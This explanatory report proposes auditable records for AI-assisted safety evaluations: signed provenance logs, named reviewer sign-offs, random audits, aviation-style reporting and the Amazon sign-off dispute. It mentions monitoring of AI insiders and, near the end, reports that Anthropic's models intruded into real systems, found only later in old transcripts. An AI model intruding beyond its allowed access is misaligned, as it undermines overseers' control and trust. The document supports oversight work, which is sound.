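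If an AI model does the grading, the record must identify that model and the instructions it received. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design for funding agencies that use AI to assess applications. The agency publishes digests of the approved model, marking criteria and instructions, and an independent party checks that the system matches them before assessment begins. An AI developer could similarly fix its grader before a test, so that nobody could loosen the criteria after seeing the scores.

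### Signing the record

Someone could still edit the record afterwards, but a digital signature makes such edits detectable. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code from the record, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether the record has changed since it was signed.

Software companies already use methods of this kind, such as in-toto, to show how they made a program. With in-toto, the project's owners list the expected steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a statement containing the digests of its input and output files. If the file that leaves one step doesn't match the file that enters the next, a checker knows that someone changed it in between.

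SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets increasingly strict requirements for records of how software was built. As *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) explains, a SLSA record identifies the finished file, the system that built it, the build settings and the other software it depended on. At the stricter levels, the build system must produce and sign the record itself, so the programmer can't misreport how the software was built.

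Neither method was designed for safety evaluations. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026) notes that both establish who carried out which build or release step, but do not track the many small changes people make while working with AI. Keita and Homan add that in-toto does not tie a test score to the computation behind it. Kainan and Hershman fill part of the gap by using in-toto's format to write a statement that lists the AI sessions behind a piece of work.

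Keita and Homan want an independent service to hold the secret key, because an author with the key could sign an invented result. At an AI developer, a separate infrastructure team could hold it, or an outside assessor could do so for the most important tests. The AI agents should also be unable to change the logs.

A valid signature does not make a record true or complete, as Kainan and Hershman acknowledge. In the invented example, the 4% could have valid signatures, because the script did produce it, and still be wrong, because the script was rejecting correct answers. A person has to discover that error.

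### A named person's sign-off

The last part of the record is therefore a signed statement from a named person about what they checked. Kainan and Hershman's format requires an accountable owner's name but makes reviewers' names optional, and in their worked example the owner and the reviewer are the same person. That might be enough for a small change to a shop's website, but a safety evaluation that could affect a release needs a reviewer who did not write the code.

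The sign-off should apply only to the version the reviewer examined. If an agent later edits the script, the script's digest changes and the software should prompt for a new check. The form should also accept "nobody has read this" as an answer.

| Part of the record | What it could contain for the network test | What a reviewer still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Session log | Model B wrote the scoring script and its tests | Did the researcher read them? |
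| Links to files | Digests of the script, the tests and the log | Is the script correct? |
| Record of runs | Two abandoned runs, then a full run with 8 recorded successes | Why did the researcher abandon the first two? |
| Signature | Proof that nobody has edited the record since | Was anything missing from it? |
| Sign-off | A colleague compared 30 recorded failures with their transcripts | Are the other 162 right? |

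The parts of this record all use existing technology, but there is little evidence about how well they work together. Kainan and Hershman describe a design but report no results from using it. They work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and releasing code and would benefit if companies adopted such records. Keita and Homan's system is in use, though they describe it as unfinished.

### What developers say they log

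Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027, a state its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* calls "eyes on everything". It plans to use AI to analyse these records for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. Its February risk report already listed automatic monitoring of staff's Claude Code use and monitoring of pull requests among its safeguards.

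The plan is meant to prevent theft, sabotage and tampering with training. The published goal does not mention telling reviewers which parts of an evaluation AI wrote, but the same records could show them this if Anthropic linked the records to its scores and let reviewers look them up. Anthropic may also change the goal or miss the date. It describes the whole roadmap as subject to change, and in May it postponed another target from that month to September because it had put the staff on more urgent work.

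Anthropic has made progress on recording which model produced a piece of text. In October it reported that it now signs all its internal traffic in tokens, the small units of text that its models read and write. It has also built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of model weights, the numbers that define a trained model. The original purpose, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, was to detect attackers who had altered a model. A reliable record of which model produced each script would also help a reviewer avoid checking it with a closely related model.

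OpenAI evidently keeps detailed records too, since it has reported how long its agents worked and on which phases of research. It has also published an account of how it monitors its coding agents. Outsiders can't tell from these disclosures whether an OpenAI reviewer who doubts a score can find the session behind it.

Even a large company may lack complete data on its staff's AI use. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) relied on a survey, answered by 2,989 of a company's engineers, because data on how often they accepted an AI assistant's suggestions was not reliably available for everyone. A developer that plans to audit disclosures against logs should first check that the logs cover the whole team.

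### Random audits

An auditor can take a random sample of finished work and check each author's disclosures against the session logs. Suppose the auditor samples 5% of items and a team has 20 undisclosed uses of AI, each in a different item. The auditor has a 95% chance of missing each one and about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of missing all 20, so the chance of catching at least one is about 64%.

| Share of items audited | Chance of catching at least one of 5 undisclosed uses | Chance of catching at least one of 20 |
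|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% |

These figures apply only if the auditor recognises every undisclosed use in the sample. If the auditor recognised 80% of them, the 64% figure would fall to about 56%.

An audit of 5% of items is better at revealing a widespread habit than at deterring one person. Someone with a single undisclosed use has a 5% chance of getting caught, the same chance that made silence the better choice in the earlier payoff model. With the penalties in that example, a selfish researcher would disclose only if the audit covered more than 10% of items. A team could check every evaluation that might change a release decision and sample the rest.

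Random selection also removes one reason to hide AI use. In *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use* (2026), a student said that if you admit to using AI, "the teacher might check your assignment more carefully." A random audit is equally likely to pick a piece of work whether or not its author disclosed AI use, so disclosure brings no extra scrutiny.

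An audit that finds no undisclosed AI use can also give reviewers reason to put more trust in work not labelled as AI-assisted. If 5% of a team's items contained undisclosed AI use, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. After 60 clean results, reviewers could therefore be fairly confident that the true rate was below 5%.

### Aviation's reporting system

As well as using audits to make silence riskier, a developer can adopt non-punitive reporting, which protects people who report their own errors or omissions. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System is the best-known example. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about the approach, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots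 but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. It removes names and other identifying details before adding the reports to a database, and a federal regulation prevents the FAA from using the reports to punish the people who sent them.

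Reporting a mistake to NASA within ten days can also protect a pilot if the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way. The FAA may still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension. This gives pilots a selfish reason to report, since radar or an air traffic controller may have caught the mistake anyway.

The protection does not cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or conduct that suggests a pilot is unqualified. The waiver is also unavailable to anyone the FAA has found to have broken its rules in the previous five years.

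Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers send about 100,000 reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System in a typical recent year, so many people are clearly willing to report under it. NASA uses the reports to warn the FAA and others about specific hazards. It is much harder to show how many accidents this has prevented, because although flying has become far safer since the system began in 1976, aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment have also improved. Researchers also can't use the number of reports to measure how common a mistake is, because they don't know how many people stay silent.

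An AI developer could copy parts of this system. A researcher who realised that nobody had read a scoring script could report it within ten days, or before the release decision if that came sooner, without harming their pay or promotion prospects. The team could then look for the same error handler in other tests. Random audits would give researchers a selfish reason to report, as radar does for pilots.

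Anonymity works less well for reports about AI safety research than for reports about aviation. A warning about a confusing approach to an airport is useful without the pilot's name or flight number, but a warning about a faulty safety test is of little use unless the reader knows which test. Only one or two people may have worked on that test, so naming it would often identify the person who reported it. A developer would therefore have to rely more on a promise not to punish people than on anonymity. An outside body could receive the reports, as NASA does in aviation to keep reporting separate from enforcement, and check that the developer kept its promise.

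It makes sense to protect researchers who forgot to disclose their use of AI or didn't know they had to. But aviation's rules exclude deliberate violations from protection, so a researcher who hid AI use on purpose would have a reason to keep hiding it. A developer could offer a one-time amnesty when it introduced the system, which would reveal past violations without committing the developer to forgive new ones.

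### Protection for people who report others

A researcher may also learn that a colleague or manager is hiding something. Whistleblower law offers some protection, though mostly for serious cases. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop the most capable models. These companies may not retaliate against such employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on the company's response.

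An unlabelled script would rarely meet that standard by itself, but SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who knew that a company had knowingly published a wrong score for a dangerous ability might therefore be protected. Staff with smaller concerns depend on the company's own policies, so a developer should extend the same promise against retaliation to a colleague who asks why nobody has read a script.

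### Credit for checking, and usage data

People will check more work if checking helps their careers. One university course rewarded disclosure by giving students extra credit for describing their AI use. Teams reported using AI in 25 of 38 submissions for the first assignment and 17 of 39 for the second, according to *Code Is Cheap. Show Me the Talk* (2026). The course had no comparison group without the bonus, so the reward's effect is unknown.

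An AI developer would do better to reward checking than disclosure, since anyone can write a disclosure. The evaluation report could name the person who compared scores with transcripts, and the company could count that work towards promotion as it counts new code. But if reviewers earn credit for each fault they report, they will report trivial ones, and if they earn it for each script they approve, they will read quickly. A reviewer who studies a sound script and finds nothing has also done useful work, and the company could recognise such careful reviewers by planting a few known faults among the scripts and crediting those who find them.

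Managers should not see individual AI usage data when they decide on pay or promotion. Staff will run agents they don't need if heavy use looks good, and if it looks bad they will hide what they do, making the logs less useful for safety. Managers may lose little by giving up this data. Fortune reported in May 2026 that Goldman Sachs's technology chief does not find it useful to track individual AI use, and instead watches how quickly engineers turn ideas into working products. Managers could still see whether each evaluation had a complete record and a named reviewer.

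This rule needs an exception for serious misconduct. If an audit shows that someone invented the hand-marked answers in a sign-off, the company should be able to act on it. Staff need to know about the exception in advance, or they will assume the promise means nothing.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

A reported rule at Amazon would have added checks to AI-assisted work, whether or not this discouraged disclosure. In March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported on an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. According to the report, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes both the report and the company's denial.

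Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Both accounts may be partly right. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that Amazon announced a 90-day "code safety reset" with temporary "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of its retail systems. If those checks applied to every such change, Amazon could truthfully say it had no special approval rule for AI.

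The Amazon case therefore does not show whether a sign-off rule for AI-assisted work succeeds or fails. If engineers kept labelling their AI use after a company introduced such a rule, that would be a counterexample to the worry that extra checks discourage disclosure, but nobody has published such figures from Amazon. As reported, the rule would have given junior engineers a reason not to mention AI in their descriptions, and would not have covered senior engineers at all. Checks based on the importance of the system avoid both problems.

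The incident Amazon describes is also a good argument for session logs. If the engineer wrote the change by hand after reading the AI's advice, a label for AI-written code would not have applied. A session log could have preserved the question and the answer, and perhaps the wiki page the answer was based on.

The paperwork is also in dispute. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the outages, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about them. If Amazon is right about the causes, the deletion may have corrected a mistake. If not, it removed information the people at the meeting needed. A record that kept earlier versions and the reasons for each change would help to establish which happened.

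### Surveillance, unapproved tools and unread logs

Researchers may reasonably object to a system that records everything they ask an AI tool, because their requests can reveal half-formed ideas, embarrassing gaps in their knowledge and private matters. Workers in an experiment described earlier relied less on AI when others could see them using it, and did worse as a result. Constant recording could have the same effect.

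Limits on access would answer much of this objection. A reviewer needs only the sessions behind a particular script, so the company could release just those, keep a list of who opened them, and delete unrelated material after a fixed period. It can promise not to use logs to judge ordinary mistakes or how much help someone needed, but it can't honestly promise that they will never count against anyone. Anthropic, for example, plans to search its records for concerning behaviour by insiders.

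Some staff might respond by moving to unapproved AI tools, and the company would then have no record of those sessions. This would be worse than an undisclosed session on an approved tool, because it could also expose confidential work. Staff at an AI developer have less reason to do this than most workers, since their employer gives them some of the best models available. The company can reduce the temptation further by making approved tools easy to use and letting people report outside sessions without punishment. If a script has no recorded session, the company should ask the author about it without assuming misconduct, because they may have written it by hand.

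The last objection is that a company can collect logs for years without anyone reading them. thezvi is sceptical of reassurances based on automated monitoring, partly because Anthropic found its models' intrusions into real systems only when it searched old transcripts.

However, much of the benefit doesn't require anyone to read whole logs. Software can check that every score has a linked script, an approved grader and a named reviewer, and block a result if any of these is missing. People can then concentrate on auditing a sample. If a release depends on 60 scoring scripts and a team audits 20% of them, examining those 12 scripts at two hours each takes 24 hours, or about three working days for one person.
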